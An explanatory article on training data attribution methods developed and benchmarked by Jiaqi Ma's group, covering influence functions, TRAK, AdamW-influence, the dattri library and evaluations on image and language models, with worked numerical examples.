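# Jiaqi Ma's work on training data attribution and the dattri library

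## What it means to attribute a model's output to its training data

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. The output can be the probability that a classifier gives to a label, the error on a test sentence, or any other number computed from the trained model. An attribution method takes the model, the training set and the chosen output, and returns one score for each training example. Engineers use these scores to find mislabelled examples, and others hope to use them to work out what a company owes the people whose data it trained on.

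Jiaqi W. Ma is an assistant professor of information sciences at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. His group develops attribution methods and studies where they go wrong. It also publishes open-source software for running and comparing them: the dattri library, which Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *dattri*, and its 2026 companion, dattri-LLM. According to the Siebel School's page *Jiaqi Ma*, he received a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, in August 2026 for a project on data attribution and curation for web-scale AI.

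### From retraining to a formula

The most direct reading of "contributed" is counterfactual. An example's contribution is how much the output changes when the model is retrained without it, which is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring this takes no theory, but doing it for every example in a training set of a million would require a million more training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted an older formula from robust statistics that estimates the effect from the already trained model.

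The formula uses two quantities from calculus, the per-example gradient and the Hessian. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the total loss (the error over all the training examples) as small as possible. The per-example gradient is the direction in which one example's loss changes fastest as the parameters change. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss with respect to the parameters, and it describes how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

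Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, begin the derivation by putting a weight in front of each example's loss:

L(θ, w) = w₁ℓ₁(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ)

With every weight at 1 this is ordinary training, and setting wᵢ to 0 removes example i. The trained parameters, θ̂, depend on the weights. Since they sit at the minimum, the gradients there must cancel:

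w₁∇ℓ₁(θ̂) + … + wₙ∇ℓₙ(θ̂) = 0

Now let wᵢ slide smoothly instead of jumping from 1 to 0. The sum has to stay at zero the whole way, so its derivative with respect to wᵢ is zero as well. That derivative has two parts. One is ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂), because example i counts for slightly more. The other is H · dθ̂/dwᵢ, where H is the Hessian, because the parameters shift and every gradient shifts with them. Solving for the shift gives

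dθ̂/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

The last step is the chain rule. If f is the output of interest, then

df/dwᵢ = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

Removal changes wᵢ by −1, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is the same expression with a plus sign. This is the influence function. An example influences an output when its gradient aligns with the output's gradient, after the inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat. The factor H⁻¹∇f takes a lot of computation but is the same for all training examples, so Koh and Liang compute it once per output and then take one dot product per example.

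Sign conventions vary between papers, so a positive score can mean opposite things in two papers that use the same method. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of giving an example more weight, which keeps the minus sign. *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Ma's group, defines it as the effect of removing the example and uses a plus sign. Many papers also average the loss over examples instead of summing it, which introduces a factor of 1/n.

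The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the model has been trained to reach it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, a problem the next section covers. When both conditions hold, the formula can be very accurate. Koh and Liang tested it on a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, and retrained the model each time. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes.

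### Four numbers by hand

Fitting a mean is one of the simplest training problems. The model has one parameter, θ, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The average of the training numbers minimizes the total loss, so for the training set 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best θ is 4.

At θ = 4, the gradient for a number x is 4 − x. Each of the four examples adds 1 to the second derivative, so the Hessian is 4. If the output is θ itself, the influence function predicts that removing x will change the mean by (4 − x)/4.

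| Example to remove | Mean of the rest | Leave-one-out effect | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 2.00 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

Every estimate is too small by the same factor, n/(n − 1), or 4/3 for n = 4, so their order is still right. With a thousand numbers, the gap would be a tenth of a percent.

In ordinary linear regression, the factor differs between examples. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that the influence function understates the effect of removing an example by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, a standard measure of how strongly a data point pulls the fitted line towards itself. Every example has leverage 1/n when the model is a mean, but an outlier in a regression can have far more, so the formula understates its effect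 the most. The paper proves that, for some datasets, this makes the influence function pick the wrong example as the single most influential one. The result matters because researchers had generally treated the formula as accurate for linear models.

The Newton step addresses this error by dividing by the Hessian of the remaining examples instead of the Hessian of all of them. In the table, that means dividing by 3, so the prediction for removing 10 becomes exactly −2. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that the step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic. They also prove, for logistic regression on idealised data, that it comes much closer to retraining than the influence function does when the number of parameters is much larger than the number of examples removed. But the Newton step is rarely used at scale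 because each new removal requires a new inverse Hessian.

### Retraining methods and gradient methods

The leave-one-out effect can understate the importance of duplicated data. If a training set holds two copies of a photograph, deleting one will probably change nothing, so both copies score near zero even though together they may matter a great deal. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to influence functions in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Several other methods define contribution differently.

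One group of methods retrains the model many times on parts of the data. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) introduces Data Shapley, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. An example's value is the average improvement it brings when added to a subset of the other examples, over all possible subsets. A duplicated photograph gets credit here because many of those subsets don't contain the other copy. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of examples, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orderings of the data and stop partway through each one once further examples make little difference.

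Datamodels are a more statistical approach. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For each target image, they then fitted a linear model that predicts a classifier's output from which training images were present. The fitted weights are the attribution scores. On fresh random subsets, the predictions correlated with the true outputs at above 0.99, which is remarkably high for such a simple predictor. Training this many classifiers was feasible only because a small classifier trains in seconds.

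Gradient methods avoid this retraining, and the influence function is the best known of them. TracIn, from Pruthi and colleagues, drops the influence function's Hessian. At each of several saved checkpoints, it takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient and multiplies it by the learning rate, then adds up the results. The sum approximates the total drop in test loss from the training steps that used that example, so TracIn is an early form of trajectory-based attribution. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) distinguishes it from leave-one-out because TracIn holds the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time.

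*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced representer points, a method that uses only a network's last layer. With the right penalty on that layer's weights, the network's raw score for a class is exactly a weighted sum of similarities between the test input and the training inputs. Each term is one training example's contribution, which can be positive or negative.

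*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) builds on the good leave-one-out formulas that exist for logistic regression. It replaces the network's output with a linear approximation around the trained parameters, which behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are the per-example gradients. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to make it much shorter, then applies a simplified Newton-step formula. It averages the results over an ensemble of models trained on random subsets of the data and shrinks small scores to zero. In the 2023 experiments, TRAK did about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

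Park and colleagues simplified TRAK's formula by dropping terms that include the leverage correction from the four-number example, which they found made little difference. A later theoretical analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), finds that approximating leave-one-out adds almost no error, whereas the straight-line approximation adds a substantial amount. The straight-line approximation still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones, but a random projection that is too short can prevent even that. The formal results cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most large networks.

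### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) as a common test for comparing such different methods. To compute it, researchers draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, and train a model on each. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples and treat the total as a prediction of the model's output. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and averaged the outputs of five models per subset to reduce noise from training.

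The four numbers have six subsets of size two. A score must now measure the effect of including an example, so the signs in the earlier table flip. The scores for 1, 2, 3 and 10 are −0.75, −0.50, −0.25 and +1.50.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1, 3 | −1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2, 3 | −0.75 | 2.5 |
| 1, 10 | +0.75 | 5.5 |
| 2, 10 | +1.00 | 6.0 |
| 3, 10 | +1.25 | 6.5 |

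Both columns rise together, so the rank correlation is 1. Removing 3 and 10 leaves the first subset, whose mean is 2.5 below the original 4, but the scores predict a drop of only 1.25. The rank correlation doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the values, not their size.

### When effects do not add up

Better scores for single examples would not close the gap. The true leave-one-out effects of 3 and 10 are +0.33 and −2, which sum to −1.67, but the true effect of removing both is −2.5, because the effect of removing 3 depends on whether 10 is there. In the full set, 3 is below the mean, so removing it raises the mean. Once 10 is removed, the mean is 2, and removing 3 lowers it by 0.5.

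Hu and colleagues study how this affects the practical task of finding the k or fewer examples whose removal changes some quantity most. Economists do this to check whether a published finding depends on a few observations. Trying every subset is infeasible for realistic k, so the usual algorithm scores each example once and removes those with the highest positive scores. If the goal is to lower the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 as much as possible by removing up to two numbers, the algorithm removes only 10, because removing 3 alone would raise the mean. Removing both 3 and 10 would lower the mean the most.

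For linear regression, the paper proves that one-pass selection can fail even when the effect of removing each example is computed exactly. It distinguishes two causes, amplification and cancellation. In amplification, removing similar examples together has a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. If a training set contains c copies of an example with leverage h, removing all of them has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. With two copies of leverage 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one, whereas adding their individual effects would give only twice. In cancellation, two examples each have a large positive effect, but removing both has less effect than removing the stronger one alone.

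Hu and colleagues analyse a remedy that earlier researchers had proposed, which is to remove the top-scoring example, refit, rescore the remaining examples and repeat. On the four numbers, this finds 3 and 10. They prove that it finds the best pair under cancellation if that pair contains the most influential single example. Under amplification, the best pair may not contain that example, in which case the algorithm removes the wrong example first and cannot correct the mistake. In experiments on a regression about the strength of concrete, a logistic regression and a small neural network for digits, rescoring beat one-pass selection for every subset size tested. However, it requires refitting after every removal. Hu and colleagues offer no algorithm that needs less computation, and they suspect that the trade-off between accuracy and computation is inherent.

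They also conclude that, because the LDS adds scores, a method could do well on it by suiting the additive assumption rather than by tracking influence more faithfully. This is a fair worry, though the datamodels results limit how far it applies. There an additive predictor was nearly perfect on random halves of the data, and Ilyas and colleagues used the same weights to show that, for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images makes the model's prediction wrong. Those weights, however, came from hundreds of thousands of retrained models, so each one averages an example's effect over many different subsets of the other training examples. A gradient method usually measures that effect with nearly all the other examples present. Random subsets also seldom leave out a whole cluster of near-duplicates, as would happen if someone withdrew an archive of similar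 documents. A high LDS is therefore decent evidence that a method predicts the effects of random changes to a training set, but much weaker evidence that it predicts the effects of deliberate ones.

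## Where the standard influence formula fails and the group's corrections

Adding scores together introduces error, and in neural networks the scores for single examples are often wrong too. The influence function assumes that training reaches one well-defined solution and that the loss is a sum with one term per example. Methods that follow the training run step by step don't need a single solution, but they usually assume that every step is plain gradient descent. Ma's group has published a correction for each of these assumptions.

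### Models that change with the random seed

A neural network's loss has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting parameters and data order. Two runs on the same examples produce models with different gradients and Hessians, and therefore different influence scores.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe what this means for any attribution method. Let f be the output of a model retrained on some changed dataset, and f̂ the method's prediction of it. Averaged over random seeds, the squared error has two parts:

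E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can bring its prediction closer to the average output, but it can't reduce the variance, which comes from the seed and not from the data. Unless the seed is fixed, it can at best predict how an average model would respond. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) aim to predict the whole distribution of outputs instead of a single value.

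The usual remedy is to average over an ensemble of models trained from different seeds, which cancels some of the noise. TRAK averages two parts of its formula separately and then multiplies them. One part compares gradients, and the other weights each training example by one minus the model's probability for the correct label. This helps a lot, but ten models take ten times as much computation and storage as one.

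Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, asked whether the models need separate training. Their dropout ensemble starts from a few independently trained models. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step and is normally disabled once training ends, but Deng and colleagues leave it on. For each trained model, they draw up to 25 random masks, each of which switches off about 10% of the units in certain layers. They compute scores with every masked version and combine the scores as if they came from separate models. The masked versions need no further training and add no parameters.

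On all three image tasks, TRAK had a higher LDS with five trained models plus dropout than with 25 independent models. Training five models instead of 25 cuts training time by 80%. On a network that generates piano music, TRAK did better with one model plus dropout than with ten independent models.

However, much of the gain probably comes from changing random matrices rather than from dropout. TRAK shortens gradients with a random matrix, and each masked pass uses a new one. On a small digit classifier, five independent models had an LDS of 0.275, and 25 masked passes per model raised it to 0.502. Repeating the passes with dropout disabled, so that only the random matrix changed, gave 0.413, or about 60% of the improvement. Dropout also has an effect of its own. With the influence function, which uses no random matrix, one model with dropout matched ten independent models, though Deng and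 colleagues tested this only on the digit classifier.

Training several models independently still helps when dropout is used. With 25 masks each, one trained model reached 0.316 and five reached 0.502. All the masked versions of a model come from the same training run, so they provide little information about the model another seed would have produced. Each mask also requires a new round of gradients, so using 25 masks multiplies the scoring time by 25. A variant for TRAK uses the masked versions only for the example weights, which don't require gradients. It takes about half as long but needs much more memory.

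The group's other method, the LoRA ensemble, also reduces scoring time. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a network by training small added matrices while the original parameters stay fixed. Deng and colleagues train a base model for ten epochs (passes through the data), half the usual number. They then attach several sets of LoRA matrices and train each set for ten more epochs on a different random half of the data. Each set gives a slightly different model, and TRAK combines them all.

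On the music network, one base model with three LoRA versions had about the same LDS as five independent models. It took 78.4% less training time and 60.5% less scoring time, and had 79.6% fewer parameters to store. The group tested the LoRA ensemble only on this network, which was the largest in the paper at about 13 million parameters but tiny by the standards of language models.

### Losses that tie examples together

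Averaging over seeds doesn't help when the loss can't be split into one term per example, because the influence function works by changing the weight on a single example's term.

Cox regression, a standard model in medical statistics, breaks this rule. It estimates how a patient's features affect the risk of an event such as death. Suppose that patient A dies in month 2, patient B dies in month 5, and patient C is still alive when the study ends in month 9. If the model gives them relative risks a, b and c, the loss is

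L = −log[a/(a + b + c)] − log[b/(b + c)]

Each term corresponds to one death, and its denominator is the sum of the risks of everyone still under observation at that time. C did not die, so C has no term but appears in both denominators. If all three patients have equal risk, the model gives A a one-in-three chance of dying first and B a one-in-two chance of dying next. Without C, A's chance rises to one in two and B's to certainty. Removing C therefore changes the terms for both A and B, and C has no term of its own whose weight could represent that change.

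Ranking losses, which compare items with one another, have the same problem. So do contrastive losses, which train a model to place related items close together and unrelated ones far apart. In their work on the Versatile Influence Function, Deng and colleagues treat all of these as cases of a non-decomposable loss L(θ, b), where the vector b contains a 1 for every object present in training and a 0 for every object absent. The definition also covers losses that are ordinary sums over training objects.

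The entries of b can't slide between 1 and 0, because the loss may have no meaning in between. But it is always possible to compute the loss with object i and the loss without it, which Deng and colleagues write as L(θ, 1) and L(θ, 1₋ᵢ). At the trained parameters θ̂, the gradient of the full loss is zero. Once object i is gone, the gradient at the same point is ∇L(θ̂, 1₋ᵢ), which is generally not zero, so the parameters have to move. The Hessian H gives the approximate change in the gradient for a shift δ, so the new solution should satisfy

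∇L(θ̂, 1₋ᵢ) + Hδ ≈ 0

Since ∇L(θ̂, 1) is zero, subtracting it changes nothing, and the shift is

δ ≈ H⁻¹ ∇[L(θ̂, 1) − L(θ̂, 1₋ᵢ)]

This is the Versatile Influence Function, apart from a constant factor of −n in the published definition. It applies the inverse Hessian to the gradient of the difference between the loss with object i and the loss without it. Deng and colleagues derive it from a more general definition in robust statistics of how an estimate responds to a tiny change in the data distribution. They replace the tiny change with the complete removal of object i from the dataset. Standard software can compute all the derivatives, so nobody has to derive a formula by hand for each new loss.

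When the loss is a sum, every term in the difference cancels except the removed example's, so the result is exactly the ordinary influence function. For Cox regression, statisticians derived the influence function by hand in 1985. Deng and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, their approximation differs from it by O(1/n), where n is the number of patients. Both results compare the method with the classical influence function, not with retraining, and there is no general guarantee for other losses.

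Deng and colleagues removed one object at a time, retrained, and measured the Pearson correlation between the estimated and actual changes. As a reference, they also retrained twice with different seeds and correlated the two sets of results.

| Task and dataset | Estimate against retraining | Retraining against retraining | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression, METABRIC | 0.997 | 0.997 | 593 times |
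| Cox regression, SUPPORT | 0.943 | 0.955 | 1,097 times |
| Network embedding, Karate | 0.407 | 0.419 | 1.87 times |
| Ranking, Mediamill | 0.823 | 0.999 | 20 times |
| Ranking, Delicious | 0.906 | 0.999 | 236 times |

The survival results are very good, and they show why the denominators matter. For one METABRIC patient, three of the five most influential training patients had no recorded death, so they had no term of their own in the loss and affected it only through the denominators of other patients' terms.

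For ranking, the estimates' correlations with retraining are only 0.823 and 0.906. Random seeds can't explain the gap, because two retraining runs agree almost perfectly. The paper's claim that the method matches retraining in every setting is therefore too strong for ranking, though the correlations are still useful, especially at 20 and 236 times the speed.

The network task places the 34 members of a karate club on a map according to their social ties, and training relies on random walks through the network. The estimate is about as good as a second retraining run, but the two retraining runs barely agree with each other. Correlations were also low when Deng and colleagues replaced the linear Cox model with a small neural network, at 0.238 for the estimate and 0.219 for the retraining reference. A better formula can't do much to raise these correlations, since most of the measured effect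 is noise from training.

Correlation also does not measure scale, and Deng and colleagues note that on the karate network the absolute sizes of the estimates tend not to match the measured effects. The scores are therefore better for ranking objects than for stating how much each one contributed. The formal derivation assumes a convex loss. Computing the full Hessian ran out of memory on a network with 41,000 parameters, but two approximations avoided this and ran on networks twice that size. Deng and colleagues released the preprint in December 2024 and published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

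### Training with AdamW

The influence function and the versatile influence function use only the model at the end of training. Trajectory-based attribution uses the recorded training steps instead, and TracIn was an early example. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examine how well this approach works in practice in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*

They measure success against the single-step removal effect (TSLOO). To compute it, they go back to one recorded training step, leave one example out of that step's batch, and replay all the later steps with the same data in the same order. The effect is the resulting change in the final model's loss on a chosen test example. It differs from the leave-one-out effect, which removes the example from all of training. If training passes through the data three times, each example has three single-step effects, and each removes only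 one of its appearances. A method can therefore predict these effects well and still be wrong about a model trained without the example.

In plain gradient descent, each step subtracts the batch gradient multiplied by the learning rate η, which sets the size of the step. Leaving out an example with gradient g at step t therefore shifts the parameters by ηg. At every later step, the shifted parameters produce a slightly different gradient, which multiplies the shift by (I − ηH), where H is the Hessian for that step's batch. Over a run of T steps, the predicted change in the test loss ℓ is

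η ∇ℓ(θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{t+1}) g

This is SGD-influence, a method from 2019. But most modern models train with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for each parameter. The first moment, m, averages recent gradients, and the second moment, v, averages their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Here g is the gradient of the whole batch, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the weight on earlier batches decays in the averages. AdamW corrects both averages for starting at zero, then moves each parameter by roughly η · m/√v. It also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

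AdamW differs from plain gradient descent from the first step. Suppose a model has one parameter and the batch contains two examples with gradients 3 and 1. Plain gradient descent takes a step of 4η, or 3η without the second example. In AdamW, the bias-corrected m and √v are both 4, so their ratio is 1 and the step is η. Without the second example both are 3, and the step is still η. Leaving the example out doesn't change the first step, but it changes m and v, which alters later steps. SGD-influence gets this wrong because it tracks only the parameters.

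AdamW-influence, the correction by Deng and colleagues, tracks the parameters and both moments, m and v, together. It subtracts a small fraction of the example's gradient gₑ from the batch gradient g. Per unit of that fraction, m changes by −(1 − β₁)gₑ and v by −2(1 − β₂)g·gₑ, where the 2 comes from differentiating g². These changes shift the parameters. At the next step, the batch gradient changes by the Hessian H times that shift, which changes both moments again, while the earlier changes to m and v are multiplied by β₁ and β₂. This repeats until training ends.

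Following each example forwards would take too long, so the method passes backwards through the recorded run once and builds a matrix that maps a disturbance at any step to the resulting change in the final parameters. This takes about three times the memory and computation of SGD-influence. That is too much for large models, so Deng and colleagues use a random subset of the parameters. For the language models, they average over ten such subsets.

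They tested the method on two small digit classifiers and two language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and Meta's Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the single-step removal effect at the lowest and highest learning rates tested, using the smallest of three GPT-2 training sets.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
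|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.000001 | 0.833 | 0.948 |
| | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional network | 0.000001 | 0.523 | 0.767 |
| | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.048 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |

AdamW-influence is better in every row, and for GPT-2 it turns a weak estimate into a good one. Percentages would be misleading, though, because the convolutional network's correlation at a learning rate of 0.001 rises by 500% but only from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still nearly useless.

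The Llama result also comes from a training run of only 64 steps (512 examples in batches of eight). The learning rate was scheduled to rise gradually over 100 steps, so it never reached its stated value.

A control experiment supports the explanation that the formula's accuracy depends on whether it matches the optimizer. When Deng and colleagues trained the digit classifiers with plain gradient descent, SGD-influence did clearly better, scoring 0.808 against 0.036 in one case.

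The remaining error depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of training steps left. AdamW-influence approximates the effect of a disturbance as linear, but the true effect is nonlinear. A larger learning rate moves the parameters further at each step, which makes the approximation less accurate, and the errors build up until training ends. For examples used near the end of the run, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at all three learning rates in this part of the study. Doubling GPT-2's training set from 512 to 1,024 blocks of text doubled the number of steps, and at the highest learning rate the correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327.

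Deng and colleagues also derive an error proxy, which estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. At each later step, it combines the learning rate with the squared size of the disturbance and its effect on the gradient, and it sums the results. On the two digit classifiers, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so a user could tell which scores deserve less trust. However, the proxy estimates error in the parameters, not in the test loss, so it can't correct a score or give it a margin of error.

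It is less certain that the straight-line approximation causes most of the remaining error, because AdamW-influence also approximates the Hessian and the analysis doesn't separate the two sources of error. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, also uses a straight-line approximation, but it computes the derivative exactly through the entire training run, including the optimizer's moments. It fixes the seed and changes an example's weight at every step where the example appears, which brings it closer to the leave-one-out effect for one specific model.

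When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. These figures are for removing groups of examples and are not directly comparable with those for AdamW-influence, but they suggest that a straight-line approximation can work very well if the derivative is exact. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which sometimes means altering the training procedure. Its main drawback is that it needs three to five times the computation of a full training run for every test output, whereas AdamW-influence can reuse one backward pass for any number of outputs.

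## The dattri libraries, their benchmark and the cost of large models

Each of these corrections was tested in its own experiments, so comparing them fairly requires running every method on the same models and data. Deng and colleagues built dattri partly for this purpose and presented it in 2024 in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It works with models written in PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks.

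### One attribution run

The introductory example in dattri's documentation attributes a digit classifier's loss on 100 test images to 1,000 training images. The user writes the loss function and combines it with the trained model into a task, then picks an attributor, dattri's term for an attribution method. The example uses the influence function. One call takes the training data and does the computation shared by all test images. A second call takes both sets of images and returns a 1,000-by-100 table of scores. To try another method, the user mostly just swaps the attributor, because the task can hold several checkpoints and an output other than the loss.

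Many attributors share the same computationally heavy operations, so dattri also provides these as separate functions that developers of new methods can reuse. The most important is the product of the inverse Hessian and a vector. Even a network with 110,000 parameters has a Hessian with about 12 billion entries, which makes it too large to build and invert. But multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as a few gradients, and the conjugate gradient method repeats such products to solve Hx = v, which gives H⁻¹v without forming H. Other functions handle random projection, dropout ensembles and the Fisher information matrix, which can be used in place of the Hessian and needs only first derivatives.

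Among earlier libraries, pyDVL and OpenDataVal focused on data valuation, including retraining methods like Data Shapley, while Influenciae focused on influence functions. dattri put the main gradient methods for neural networks behind one interface and added trained models to test them on.

### The 2024 benchmark

The original benchmark had six settings, which Deng and colleagues list in the project's documentation.

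| Data | Model | Parameters | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Logistic regression | 7,840 | Leave-one-out, LDS, label errors |
| MNIST digits | Small neural network | 110,000 | Leave-one-out, LDS, label errors |
| CIFAR-2 photographs | ResNet-9 | 4.8 million | LDS |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-9 | 4.8 million | Label errors |
| Shakespeare | nanoGPT | 10.7 million | LDS |
| MAESTRO piano music | Music Transformer | 13.3 million | LDS |

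The leave-one-out measure is the correlation between a method's scores and the true effects of removing single examples. To measure those effects, Deng and colleagues trained 5,000 models for each of the two MNIST settings, one for each training image, with that image left out. Users can download the retrained models, so they can test a new method without repeating the training.

As of 2024, influence functions did well on logistic regression, which meets the formula's assumptions. No method tracked the leave-one-out effects on the small neural network, probably in large part because of training noise. On the larger models, only TRAK with an ensemble had a useful LDS.

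The label-error test measures whether a method can find training images that were deliberately mislabelled. It scores each training image by its influence on its own loss and checks whether the mislabelled images rank highest. This usually works because a wrong label produces a large loss and a long gradient g, so the dot product of g with itself is large. Cosine similarity divides that product by the length of each gradient. Since any vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, every image gets the same score and the test does no better than guessing.

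The current package page, dattri's *A Library for Efficient Data Attribution*, adds a seventh setting to the benchmark, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 4,656 blocks of Wikipedia text, with LDS as the measure. The package also includes newer attributors designed for larger models. In late November 2026 it was at version 0.3.0, under the MIT licence.

### Settings that change the ranking

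Attribution methods have their own settings, and benchmarks have mostly used the values from the original papers. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ma's group, varied these settings on three dattri models and measured the LDS against 50 retrained models each time.

One of the most important hyperparameters is the regularization term λ, which influence functions add to every diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, with a second derivative of 0.0001, the inverse magnifies that direction 10,000 times. Setting λ to 0.01 limits the magnification to about 100. In one experiment, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the influence function's LDS.

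The best values also differed between models. Computing scores from the model after five epochs worked best for the small digit network but poorly for ResNet-9. In some cases a model trained for longer gave worse scores, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. They do explain why TRAK's LDS sometimes fell when Park and colleagues kept longer projected gradients, even though these preserve more information. Longer gradients make the matrix in TRAK's formula closer to uninvertible, and TRAK's default λ of zero does not correct this. With a well-chosen λ, longer gradients raise the LDS.

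These results make the 2024 ranking less reliable, because a method may have come last only because it was not tuned enough. But tuning takes a lot of compute, since computing the LDS for any choice of settings requires retrained models, and attribution is meant to avoid retraining.

For λ, Wang and colleagues offer a way around this. With F as the Fisher matrix and ∇f as the gradient of the output, they compute

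tₖ = ∇fᵀ (F + λI)⁻ᵏ F ∇f

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃)

The ratio ξ lies between 0 and 1 and requires only the trained model. They average it over a set of test examples and choose the λ that brings the average closest to 0.5. The theory behind this is incomplete because they prove only that the correlation behind the LDS still rises with λ whenever another quantity exceeds ξ. Computing that quantity requires retraining, so they replace it with 0.5, which worked in their experiments. Across six combinations of data, model and projection length, the chosen λ was generally much better than zero and often close to the best. The paper has no similar shortcut for the other settings.

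### Attribution against simpler tools

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is impractical, so *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on practical tasks. Ma is one of the paper's two senior authors. The tasks are choosing training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to the documents the model learned them from. No method was best at all three, and methods that use no gradients sometimes did as well or better.

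Choosing fine-tuning data for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave the least encouraging results. LESS, a gradient method designed for this task, scored 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2 on three standard tests, while random selection averaged 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6. RDS+, which compares the model's internal activations for two texts, scored 62.4, 59.6 and 66.9 with about half as much computation as LESS.

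For toxicity, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. In a harder version, they also added examples in which a toxic request is safely refused, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. WildGuard is a separate classifier trained to recognise harmful text.

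| Method | Without safe look-alikes | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Activation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Adding the look-alikes hurt every similarity method but barely affected the classifier. A classifier is therefore probably the better choice for removing toxic data, unless no classifier covers the unwanted behaviour.

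Cosine similarity outperforms the plain dot product here because it ignores gradient length, which stops a few examples with very long gradients from dominating every ranking. However, it is useless for finding label errors because gradient length is the signal that reveals a wrong label.

Attribution looked best at tracing facts. Earlier tests favoured keyword search because the supporting document usually shared words with the answer. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage by changing names in the documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, and training the model on the false version. On a one-billion-parameter model, LESS placed 50.0% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 37.6% for activation similarity and 30.5% for keyword search. But on the eight-billion-parameter model, gradient cosine similarity and activation similarity were practically tied, at 62.6%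 and 62.5%. Two of the more elaborate methods, DataInf and EK-FAC, could not run at that size.

### Shrinking the gradients

The obstacle at this scale is the size of the gradients. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the gradient for one training example takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing the gradients for a million examples would take 16 petabytes. Gradient compression shortens each gradient, usually by multiplying it by a dense random matrix. This is slow because every entry of the gradient contributes to every entry of the result.

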